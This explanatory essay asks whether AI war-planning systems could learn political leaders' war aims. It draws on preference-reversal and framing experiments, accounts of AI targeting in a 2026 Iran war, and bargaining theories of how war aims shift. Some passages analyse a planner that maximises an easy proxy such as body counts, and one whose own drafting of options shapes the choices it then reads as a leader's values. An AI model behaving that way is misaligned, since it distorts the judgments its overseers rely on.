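# Do political leaders hold stable war aims that an AI could learn?

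## What it would mean for an AI to learn a leader's war aims

A war aim is an outcome a leader wants from a war, such as the return of a province, the end of a weapons programme or the fall of a hostile government. Commanders plan campaigns to serve these aims, but scholars disagree about how firmly leaders hold them. Some think a leader's values stay steady and only the demands based on them change as the fighting goes well or badly. Others think leaders work out what they want during the war. This disagreement now matters in practice because armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help plan operations.

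An AI war planner, meaning a system that proposes or compares military courses of action in pursuit of political aims, has to rank plans. Suppose one plan for a campaign destroys most of the enemy's missile batteries, while another destroys fewer but keeps a channel open for negotiation. Which plan is better depends on what the war is for, and information about batteries and roads can't settle that. The planner therefore needs a definition of success that a computer can use, covering which outcomes count and how much of one is worth giving up for another. Without it, the ranking will follow whatever is easy to count. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, lists US defence secretary Robert McNamara's "body count" in Vietnam as a historical failure. A planner that maximised enemy deaths could do so very effectively without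 serving the war's political aims.

Officials could write the statement of success by hand, but one proposal is to have the system learn it from what leaders say and choose. That only works if leaders hold aims that the system can learn. The phrase "war aims" also covers at least three different things.

### Values, statements and minimum terms

A leader's *underlying values* are how the leader ranks or weighs possible outcomes, regardless of what the leader believes is achievable. A *stated aim* is what the leader or government says the war is for, in public or in private. *Minimum terms* are the worst settlement the leader would accept now rather than fight on.

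An invented case shows how a leader's demands can change while her underlying values stay the same. A president is fighting to regain a lost province. She values the whole province at 100 and any part of it in proportion, and she counts another year of war as a loss of 20. In spring her generals give her an 80 per cent chance of retaking all of it within the year and a 20 per cent chance of retaking none. Fighting on is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 to her, so she refuses any settlement that returns less than 60 per cent of the province. By autumn the offensive has stalled and the generals put the chance of success at 30 per cent. Fighting on is now worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so she would accept 10 per cent of the province. She also changes how she describes the war in her speeches, from a fight for every last village in April to a fight for a secure border in October.

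Her estimate of the odds changed between spring and October, but her values did not. A system that had learned only her spring terms would still recommend offensives in October, whereas one that had learned her values and had the generals' new estimate could work out her October position. Underlying values are therefore the natural thing for a planner to learn, but they are also the hardest of the three to observe. The same fall to a tenth would have followed if the odds had stayed at 80 per cent and she had come to count a year of war as a loss of 70, which would be a real change in her values.

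### What has to stay stable

"Stable" also needs to be defined separately for a leader's values and minimum terms. A learner would need the leader's values in the tenth month of a war to match those in the first, or at least to change slowly enough for old evidence to remain useful. The minimum terms may swing widely, as the president's did, so long as the swings follow from news about the war.

The leader's preferences would also need to stay the same when the same options are described differently. If the president prefers one ceasefire line to another when her staff describe each by the land she keeps, she should still prefer it when they describe each by the land she gives up. The general requirement, which decision-making researchers call procedure invariance, is that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ranking. It fails when people have what psychologists call constructed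 preferences, which form while a person answers a question and depend partly on how the question is worded.

Another kind of stability is ranking two options the same way whatever other options are available. Suppose the president prefers a ceasefire to a blockade when those are her only choices. Her staff then add a full invasion to the list, which makes the blockade look moderate, and she picks the blockade. Her ranking of the ceasefire and the blockade has reversed, although neither option has changed.

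If a leader's values drift over time, old data become unreliable, but new data may correct the estimate. But if her rankings depend on how the options are worded or which ones are offered, two observations from the same afternoon can contradict each other, and collecting more of both kinds won't settle which to believe. This is a bigger problem for a planner than for a historian, because the planner writes the options. A system that drafts three options and treats the leader's pick as evidence of her values may be recording an effect of its own drafting.

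### Learning from statements and from choices

Evidence about a leader's aims comes from statements and choices. Statements include speeches, minutes, private letters and answers to direct questions. Unlike choices, they can cover outcomes that never came up for decision, but leaders speak to rally a public or unsettle an enemy as well as to inform. Asking decision makers outright for their values is an older tradition. A CIA article on an Israeli experiment describes the form of decision analysis fashionable in the 1970s, in which decision makers had to state their values explicitly and analysts expressed the options in a complex decision as equivalent gambles, on a common scale of money or utility.

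A leader's choices include ordering offensives, refusing offers and removing targets from a list. Leaders usually have to give something up to make these choices, which makes them harder to fake. The technique for learning from them is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. The inverse method starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make sense of it.

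In a simple case, learning a leader's war aims takes only arithmetic. A leader rejects an offensive in which her staff expect to lose 10,000 soldiers taking a town, and later approves one in which they expect to lose 2,000 taking the same town. If she chooses whichever option she considers better, the town is worth more to her than 2,000 soldiers and less than 10,000. Her decision on a plan expected to lose 5,000 would narrow the range further.

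Real campaigns involve many outcomes at once, so an analyst might write the reward as a weighted sum, for example

R = w₁ × (territory gained) − w₂ × (own losses) − w₃ × (civilian deaths),

and have a program search for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. People make mistakes, so the analyst commonly assumes that leaders choose better options more often than worse ones, and more reliably when the gap is large. That assumption is a decision rule, an account of how values turn into choices. The analyst has to bring it along, together with an account of what the leader believed at the time, and the weights that come out depend on both.

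### The case that judgment belongs to people

The best-known argument about AI and political judgment in war starts from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) break a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction, in their statistical sense, means using available information to fill in what is missing. Judgment means specifying the payoffs, or deciding what is valuable. When the price of a good falls, demand rises for the goods used with it, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. By the same reasoning, human judgment becomes more valuable as machine learning makes prediction easier, because each new prediction needs somebody to say what would count as a good result.

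People can sometimes make that judgment once, in advance, and a machine can then apply it to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether this is possible and how much good data exists.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Well-defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

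An AI war planner's work spans the bottom row, with comparing routes and munitions on the left and saying what the campaign should achieve on the right. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider setting objectives and limits the highest act of judgment a commander performs, and they expect little help from AI with it. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) adds that quality data and clear judgment, the two things AI most depends on, may both be missing in war. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, makes a similar point about politics, where clear goals are notoriously hard to get. He recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas held that nobody could write precise requirements for software when the conditions of its use were bound to change.

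The definitions themselves suggest a reply. If prediction means filling in missing information, a leader's values seem to be one more thing to predict, and inverse reinforcement learning treats them that way. The argument then depends less on a difference in kind between prediction and judgment than on whether political judgment leaves enough consistent evidence to learn from. Goldfarb and Lindsay give reasons to doubt that it does. Existing data may stop being relevant when a mission's objectives change, and an intelligent enemy has every incentive to change the problem. Wars are also rare, so even a long-serving leader makes few of the decisions that matter most. These are good reasons to doubt the data, but they would weaken if leaders' values proved steadier than their objectives. Even then, part of the argument would hold, because correctly predicting what a president would want is different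 from her deciding it, and someone must still have the authority to act on the prediction.

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that more data and computing power will not make machine learning capable of command in war. They say machine learning relies on inductive logic, which generalises from many past cases, while command requires abductive logic, which reasons from a few puzzling facts, including facts without precedent, to the explanation that best accounts for them. They hold that neither form of logic can replace the other. Their argument is about command, but it also applies directly to war aims. An observer who hears a conciliatory speech, sees reserves moving to the front and asks what purpose would explain both is reasoning abductively. If machine learning cannot do that, it cannot infer a leader's war aims either.

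The weak step is inferring what a finished system can do from how engineers build it. Training a model is induction over a very large body of examples, but the trained model may be able to do more than induction, just as a detective who learned the trade from old cases can do more than recognise old cases. Hunter and Bowen also argue that some well-posed questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every instance of them, and they cite a proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering. But nobody has shown that human generals can answer such questions either.

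### Military AI in 2026

Both arguments predate the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, in which AI played a large part. Most of that AI was decision-support software, which gives people information and recommendations that they can accept or reject. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) distinguishes such software from weapons that can select or engage targets by themselves. The main American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir.

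*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven's role in the war. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and generated courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Palantir's system had incorporated Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024, and commanders could use the combination to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

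Fortune (2026) reported that US forces used Claude in the attack even though President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. Klare reports that the military has since recruited OpenAI and other companies in Anthropic's place. In September the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

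*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. It also notes that most military decision-support systems are still in development.

This record weakens part of Hunter and Bowen's argument. They expected AI to be of limited use in both tactical and strategic command, but it is hard to call Maven's role in choosing and sequencing strikes limited. They also set aside general-purpose AI as science fiction, but a language model that one company sells for office work and another builds into a targeting system does not fit well into the "narrow" category their argument addresses. Fast targeting does not test their claim about strategy. Opinion has shifted, though. War Room (2025), the online journal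 of the US Army War College, carried an article urging researchers to assume that human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI, and a writer in War on the Rocks expects advanced systems to propose plans that baffle commanders but could still be decisive. Both pieces argue about what to expect, without test results to support them.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction of drawn-out, ambiguous conflict fared better in the Iran war. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that commanders use the targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. In his account, the systems do not assess whether more strikes bring strategic success. By July the head of US Central Command was reportedly warning Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, nearly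 nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This is close to what Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted, but one war is thin evidence, and the United States fought several such wars before AI could have been a cause.

Even so, prediction and judgment are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A missile battery is more important than a communications node only relative to some purpose, so a list of targets ranked "by strategic importance" already contains a judgment about what the war is for, whoever made it. The division of labour then depends on officers noticing and questioning the ranking. Kahn and colleagues tested a related question in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was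 better calibrated than that of comparable members of the public. This is mildly reassuring about targets, but officers can't check a ranking of political outcomes the way they can check whether a target was identified correctly.

None of these accounts of Maven or similar systems describes one that infers what a country's own leaders want from a war, though much of this work is secret, so this is only weak evidence that no such system exists. The closest example here is a CIA tool. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes software that lets analysts converse with virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, as part of the agency's work on profiles that predict how leaders will behave. An analyst can often predict what a foreign leader will do next without knowing whether the leader wants to do it or merely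 has no better option, and for many intelligence purposes that is enough. But a war-planning system has to compare outcomes that its own country's leader has never faced, which requires knowing the leader's values.

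## How preferences form when options are presented

A system can learn a leader's attitude towards an outcome she has never faced only if she already has one. Many psychologists doubt that people usually do, and think people construct a preference when they face an unfamiliar choice.

In 1990, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires to describe three views of people's values. Slovic opens his review of the research, *The Construction of Preference*, with the same joke. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. This matches the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them with some error. The second says he calls pitches as they are, which matches the view that people know their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing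 till I call them," which matches the view that people form their values as they answer questions about them. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted the third view best.

The data a learning system needs depends on how a president arrives at her answers. If she knows her values directly, one honest answer about each is enough. If she reports real values with random error, the system can average over many answers. But if she forms her preferences in response to the questions, the average depends on which questions she happened to be asked.

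### Choosing and pricing

In the 1960s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets mostly followed the odds, while the prices they put on bets mostly followed the sums of money at stake. They suspected that people judge bets differently when choosing than when pricing. If so, they could design two bets such that a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. They tried this in several studies, including one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents.

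| | Win | Lose | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Safer bet** | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | 11 − 2 = 9 chips |
| **Long shot** | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips |

Each gambler chose between the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher.

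A gambler who prefers one bet but puts a higher price on another can lose money without playing either. Suppose she would choose a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12, and trades at those prices. Someone can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8. She then has no bet and 4 fewer chips, and the trades can be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that some people persisted in preferences and prices that exposed them to such losses.

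Such a reversal might occur because the gambler's preferences are circular, or because she prefers one bet when choosing and another when pricing. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. If someone prices the long shot at 12 chips but takes a certain 10 chips over it, she has overpriced it by her own standards. Reversals made up the usual 40 to 50 per cent of responses. Circular preferences caused only a tenth of them, and a mismatch between choosing and pricing caused the rest. In nearly two thirds of the reversals, the cause was that people overpriced the long shot.

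Slovic favours the explanation that a question asking for an amount of money makes people attend to the amounts of money in the bet. If he is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. When he and two colleagues replaced some of the cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a restaurant dinner, the reversal rate fell from 41 to 24 per cent. So attention to money explains a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

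A study of road safety comes closer to the decisions that governments make. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath described two programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people were asked to choose between them, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied which programme they should prefer. For example, the programme that saved more lives actually cost $55 million, so someone who filled in a lower figure for it should prefer the cheaper programme. Only 4 per cent of these implied choices favoured the programme that saved more lives.

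The researchers' explanation was that people need a reason to choose, and saving more lives is a good one, whereas filling in a number forces them to work out a rate of exchange. The same gap could affect an estimate of how many soldiers a leader would lose to take a town. An analyst who infers the number from the offensives she approves and rejects might find that she gives lives a lot of weight. If the analyst instead asked her how many deaths would make the town not worth taking, she might give them much less. Both methods are reasonable, and neither is obviously the correct one.

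Economists tried hard to overturn the casino result. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. In 1979 they reported new experiments, run by economists, with stronger incentives and an option to express indifference, but people still reversed their preferences. Other researchers raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participants, and they also found a substantial number of reversals.

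### Gains, losses and extra options

People can also reverse a choice when only the description of the options changes. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One version offered a choice between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version described the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

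Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave this task to politicians and to 1,557 ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report that an estimated 36 per cent of the citizens took the gamble when the options mentioned lives saved, compared with 71 per cent when they mentioned deaths.

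The standard explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that they avoid risks when they stand to gain but take risks to avoid losses. Wars offer several reference points. Suppose an army has lost a fifth of its country and then retaken half of the lost territory. A ceasefire at the current front line is a gain compared with the low point of the war but a loss compared with the pre-war border. A risky offensive may therefore seem more attractive if a briefing opens with a map of the pre-war border than if it opens with a map of the front line at the low point.

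Such results can be read more charitably. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, mention work suggesting that logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information. A general who says that a plan would hold 80 per cent of the line is probably recommending it, while one who says that it would give up 20 per cent probably is not. A president who responds to the difference may be picking up her general's advice, which is sensible. But if software produced the wording without meaning anything by it, she would be mistaking the wording for advice.

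People's choices also depend on which options they are shown, and adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Itamar Simonson and Tversky asked one group of people to choose between a Minolta camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and the group split evenly. Another group could also choose a third camera at about $470. In that group, 57 per cent took the $240 camera, and the rest divided about equally between the other two. In a related experiment, they offered people $6 or an elegant pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When they added a clearly worse pen, almost nobody chose it, but 46 per cent took the elegant one.

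This is awkward for the usual way of estimating values from choices. Analysts often write the decision rule as

P(a) / P(b) = exp(vₐ − v_b),

where P(a) is the probability of choosing option a and vₐ is its value to the chooser. Other options do not appear in the formula, so they should make no difference to the ratio. Applied to the group with two cameras, the rule says that the $170 and $240 cameras have equal value. In the group with three, people chose the $240 camera over the $170 one by about 57 to 21, which puts the gap at roughly 1 on the same scale. The rule treats both figures as estimates of the same quantity.

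These experiments compare groups, so they don't show which individuals would have chosen differently. Many people would no doubt have bought the same camera either way. A planner would face the same problem with its one leader, because it couldn't observe what she would have picked from a different list.

### Preferences that move during the decision

In all these cases somebody changed the question or the options. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak found in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* that people's preferences also shift while they are making up their minds, even when the question and the description of the options stay the same.

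Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagined they were about to graduate. They rated how desirable various features of a job would be and how important each kind of feature was to them. After a short unrelated task, they read two job offers. One offered a short commute and a private office, but a slightly lower salary and little holiday. The other had a better salary and more holiday, but a long commute and a cubicle. To tip the decision, the researchers placed one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and varied which job got which location. The students then chose a job and repeated both sets of ratings.

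Location had the intended effect. When the job with the short commute was in the lively area, 92 per cent of students chose it, and when it was in the dull area, 72 per cent chose the other job. Less expectedly, the students' views on unrelated features also shifted. Those who took the job with the short commute tended to rate the commute and the office as more important than they had before, and holiday as less important. The ratings of those who took the other job moved in the opposite direction. Salary was the only one of the four features on which the two groups' importance ratings did not clearly diverge.

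This might just be people justifying a decision after making it. To find out, the researchers repeated the experiment with another 80 students, without the information about location. They told the students to hold off deciding until it was clear whether a large corporation would buy one of the two companies and cancel its job offers. The students rated the features again while they waited, then learned that there would be no takeover, made their choice and rated the features a final time.

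The researchers combined desirability and importance into a single score, on which higher numbers favour the job with the short commute. Students leaning towards the other job scored −0.11 at the start, −0.23 while waiting and −0.27 after choosing, so most of their shift came before they had committed. Students who preferred the short commute scored 0.07, 0.08 and 0.11, and their only reliable rise came after the choice. The evidence for a shift before commitment therefore comes from one of the two groups. The groups also differed reliably in their first ratings, before anyone had seen an offer. The students seem to have strengthened a slight initial leaning rather than formed a preference from nothing.

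The importance ratings are the same kind of quantity as the weights in a reward function for territory, losses and civilian deaths. As a president moves towards approving an offensive, she may come to care more about territory and less about losses. If an analyst asks for her priorities the following week, her answer will include any changes that came from making the decision. She may be sincere and confident in that answer, as the students were.

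The shifts in the job study were fairly small. Simon and colleagues had seen bigger ones in earlier work on legal cases, and they suggest this is because legal arguments are more abstract and ambiguous, whereas a higher salary is always better than a lower one. Some war aims are as clear as salary, since nobody would rather lose more soldiers. Aims like "restoring deterrence" are much more open to interpretation, so a leader's view of their importance would probably shift more.

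Memory may explain some of this. Weber and Johnson propose that a person who has to choose searches her memory for relevant experiences and reasons, in an order that depends on the task. She looks first for good points when picking an option and for faults when rejecting one, and whatever she recalls first makes competing memories harder to recall. A president may therefore think of different considerations when staff ask which of three plans to drop than when they ask which to adopt. On this account, memories can last for decades but the selection that comes to mind varies from one meeting to the next, so people neither carry a fixed list of preferences nor build them afresh each time.

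### Whether practice settles preferences

In 1996, after his experiments with Grether, Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice, with real incentives and feedback. On this view, an observer can learn little from people's early answers in an unfamiliar task, because they are impulsive, but later answers are more reliable. If this holds for leaders, the casino and camera experiments mostly describe beginners, and a planner should give more weight to what a leader chose late in a war than to what she chose in its first week.

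Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in market settings with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It is less clear whether the participants had discovered settled preferences, because people who lose money every time they contradict themselves have a good reason to stop even if they have no such preferences.

Research on irrelevant numbers gives more reason to doubt that preferences are stable. Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson asked students whether they would sell a gamble for more or less than a sum made from the last four digits of their Social Security number, and then asked for their price. The digits influenced the price, although the students denied it. Weber and Johnson say that such effects persist even when people have experience, market feedback and good reasons to be accurate. People can then make consistent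 choices based on a partly arbitrary value.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, expected people to construct their preferences when new to a subject and to form more stable ones as they gained experience. In one study, 39 students made twelve choices among microwave ovens, picking one of three each time, and then rated all six models. In the first half of the session, 60 per cent of their choices went to an oven that they later rated below another in the same set. In the second half, the figure was 49 per cent.

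The students had become more consistent, but not by much. Someone picking at random from three ovens would miss her highest-rated one about two thirds of the time. The students began only slightly better than that, and by the end about half of their choices still conflicted with their ratings. Drifting preferences could also explain the improvement. The students gave their ratings at the end of the session, so their later choices were closer to the ratings in time and would have matched them better even if their preferences had never settled.

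Another of their studies used unpleasant noises, because few people have practice choosing between them. The 84 students earned points towards their pay by listening to sounds that differed in loudness and length. At first, some only read descriptions of the sounds, and some also sampled them. Others chose between pairs of sounds with real trade-offs, or between pairs of identical sounds in which one earned fewer points. Then everyone made 45 choices, hearing the chosen sound each time, and finally rated the sounds. Among students who had begun by sampling the sounds, choices that went against the final ratings fell from 35 per cent in the first nine trials to 21 per cent in the last nine.

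The students who began with the easy pairs were more confident in their later choices than those who began with the hard ones, but no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that these students wrongly took the ease of the task as a sign that they knew their own preferences well. Staff who pad a list of options with plans nobody could accept may have a similar effect on a president. She would choose quickly and sound sure, and a system that treated her confidence as a sign of a settled preference would be misled.

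Simonson, who had helped to show how an extra option changes choices, later argued that his field had taken the idea that preferences are constructed too far. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) he held that some preferences are inherent. They can lie dormant until a person encounters the thing they concern, but the setting of the choice does not create them. If people had no such preferences beforehand, it would be hard to explain why some new kinds of product succeed and others fail. The argument is persuasive, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know a preference in advance, because the evidence appears only when the person has the experience.

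Leaders get little of the practice that these arguments depend on. The students who listened to noises made 45 choices and heard the result of each one immediately. A president may start one war in her life, wait years to see how it turns out, and never see how the alternative would have gone. Some decisions do recur during a war. If she reviews a list of proposed air strikes every week, she will get used to weighing military targets against civilian deaths, and reports of the damage will reach her within days. But she might decide only once whether to accept a given border. If experience works as Hoeffler and Ariely think, her choices about strikes should become consistent much sooner than her choices about peace terms, and the peace terms define what the campaign is for.

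### Experiments on politicians

Most participants in these experiments were students or other members of the public. Sheffer and colleagues tested incumbent members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and concluded that they were at least as prone to these patterns as other people, even though weighing public goods against each other is part of their job.

The clearest result comes from the disease problem, which 155 politicians completed in the first round of interviews. An estimated 41 per cent took the gamble when the options were described as lives saved, and 80 per cent did when they were described as deaths. That rise of 39 percentage points compares with 35 among the citizens. The effect was strong in Belgium and Canada. Among the 29 Israeli politicians the share rose from 53 to 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. Making some politicians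 feel more accountable for their answers had no clear effect on how many gambled.

In another task, 377 politicians compared two economic plans, one with 3 per cent growth and a 3 per cent deficit, the other with 5 per cent growth and a 5 per cent deficit. The experimenters varied which plan they presented as the status quo, and 67 per cent of politicians and 64 per cent of citizens chose the plan presented that way. The margins of error overlap, and the difference comes mainly from Canada, so this is weak evidence that politicians favour the status quo more than other people do.

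The label had a large effect on both groups. Among politicians, 69 per cent chose the 3 per cent plan when it was labelled the status quo, twice the 34 per cent who chose it when the 5 per cent plan had that label. The politicians' opinions on government intervention in the economy made less difference. Under either label, those who opposed intervention and those who favoured it differed by about 6 points at most. The gap reached 11 points among politicians whom the experimenters had made to feel more accountable, though that increase could be due to chance. Only one or two survey questions measured these opinions, and a better measure might have predicted more. Still, the label predicted a politician's choice better than these opinions did. Some attachment to the status quo is reasonable, since changing a policy has costs.

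The task on sunk costs, meaning money already spent that no decision can recover, is harder to interpret. In the scenario, a government has put $500 million into loans for small businesses, and returns have fallen short of expectations by either $50 million or $200 million. Officials want another $100 million to extend the programme for a year. Of the 382 politicians, 84 per cent would approve this, compared with 71 per cent of 4,415 citizens. Sheffer and colleagues see the difference as a stronger tendency among politicians to increase a commitment to recover past losses.

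But participants were also told that officials predict the extra money will come back in full and recover the whole shortfall. Anyone who believes that forecast should say yes, whether or not they care about what the government has already spent. If past losses were driving the answers, more people should approve after the larger loss. Among the politicians, 81 per cent approved after the larger loss and 86 per cent after the smaller one, and the difference could be chance. The result fits just as well with politicians trusting official forecasts more than citizens do. The task does little to show whether governments pour resources into failing wars because of past losses.

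Jona Linde and Barbara Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave decisions about risk to Dutch members of parliament and to students. The politicians departed from the standard theory of rational choice in the same direction as the students, but by somewhat less. Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, combined the results of 162 experimental treatments given to both elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists tend to exaggerate the differences between the two. Together, these studies suggest that experience may make politicians only a little less prone to such departures than other people.

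A politician in one of these interviews reads a paragraph and answers alone, with no consequences, whereas a president deciding on an offensive may spend weeks on it with advisers who disagree. Some of those advisers will describe the options in terms that favour their own side, but an official who talks about the land the army would win back will probably meet one who talks about the soldiers it would lose. That should weaken the effect of any one description, though less so if the advisers all work from the same three options drafted by the same system.

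High stakes could weaken or strengthen these effects. They give people a reason to think harder, but larger sums of money did not remove the reversals in the gambling experiments, and a leader in wartime may be tired and short of time. The experiments also can't show how large the effect would be in war, because a 39-point shift in a choice about an imaginary disease can't tell us how many presidents would change their minds about a ceasefire. But they make it hard to assume that elected leaders are immune. Anyone who treats a leader's choices as a reliable record of her values would need some evidence that she is an exception.

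### Stable beliefs in individual leaders

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues in *Leaders at War* (2011) that American presidents brought lasting beliefs about foreign threats into office, and that these beliefs shaped how they used force. Leaders who think threats grow out of the way other states govern themselves tend to try to change those states' institutions when they intervene. Others pay attention mainly to how foreign governments behave abroad, and they try to change that behaviour without rebuilding the country. Saunders places John F. Kennedy in the first group, and Dwight Eisenhower and Lyndon Johnson in the second.

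Saunders looks for three presidents' beliefs in what they said and did before they became president, then checks whether their later interventions fit. This avoids the circular reasoning of inferring a president's beliefs from his wars and then using those beliefs to explain the wars. Three presidents are a small sample, and sorting a career's worth of speeches into two categories leaves room for judgment. But evidence from before a decision is much better than a leader's later account of it, which the decision may have coloured.

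The stability she finds is mostly in leaders' beliefs about causes. Two presidents might care equally about their country's security but disagree about whether the way a hostile government rules at home can make it dangerous. The president who believes it can would demand a new government, while the other would demand a withdrawal of troops. An outside observer could mistake this for a difference in values. A planner that made this mistake would keep recommending regime change to the first president even after good evidence had persuaded her that it would not make her country safer.

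Saunders's findings are compatible with the laboratory results because they concern broad beliefs rather than specific preferences. A president can believe for thirty years that dictatorships are dangerous neighbours and still have no settled view on how many soldiers a particular district is worth, or on whether a ceasefire this month is better than a stronger position in the spring. Her belief may rule out some plans, but a planner needs her more specific preferences to rank the rest, and those are the ones she is most likely to form when the options are in front of her.

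## Why war aims change while a war is being fought

As a war changes a leader's options, her demands may change too. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War* (1832) that a state's original political aims can change greatly during a war, and may end up entirely different, because events and their likely consequences influence them. He also held that the value of an aim should decide how much a state sacrifices for it and for how long, and that the state should give up the aim and make peace once the effort exceeds the aim's value.

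Clausewitz's remark about the effort a war demands fits a government whose values stay the same, but his remark that political objects can change during a war could also describe a government that has come to want something else.

### How demands can move while values stay fixed

The best case for steady values comes from political scientists who treat war as bargaining, among them Hein Goemans in *War and Punishment* (2000) and Dan Reiter in *How Wars End* (2009). Fighting destroys things both sides value, so both would usually do better to agree at the start on roughly the division that fighting would produce. On this account, they fight because they disagree about who would win, or because one side doesn't trust the other to keep an agreement. Each side learns from the battles and adjusts what it will accept.

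The president fighting for her lost province set her minimum terms by this kind of reasoning, which can be written as a formula. If a leader values the whole stake at v, has a chance p of winning all of it and otherwise gets nothing, and expects the fighting to cost her c, then fighting on is worth pv − c. Dividing by v gives s, the smallest share of the stake she should accept:

s = p − c/v.

Suppose fighting costs a leader a tenth of what the stake is worth to her (c/v = 0.1). If a failed offensive cuts her chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent, the minimum share of the stake she will accept falls from 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, even though the value she places on the stake (v) has not changed.

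The same arithmetic explains how fighting can make a settlement possible. Suppose her enemy thought all along that she had a 50 per cent chance of winning, and would also lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stake by fighting. The enemy would then concede up to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the stake, which was less than she insisted on before the offensive. After the offensive she would accept 0.4 or more, so both sides would accept any deal that gave her between 0.4 and 0.6.

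This formula assumes that the enemy will keep its word, but Reiter is mainly interested in leaders who doubt that. If a leader thinks a settlement has only a chance q of lasting, and that she would lose everything if it broke down, the share she needs rises to (p − c/v)/q. With p and q both at 0.5, that is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A leader who has just lost a battle might therefore demand more than she did when she was winning. Reiter uses this kind of reasoning to explain why Britain fought on after the fall of France in 1940. Its prospects were poor, but its leaders did not trust Hitler to keep a deal.

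Goemans adds the leader's own fate. Rulers of partly repressive states, he argues, could expect exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat, so a modest settlement was hardly better for them than a disaster. That gave them a reason to gamble on a large victory and to keep their terms high when the war went badly. He applies this to Germany in the First World War, whose leaders in his account raised their aims as their prospects worsened. Their values need not have changed, since they presumably wanted to survive from the start. (Whether a leader's fear of losing power is an aim or a limit on her choices is a separate problem.)

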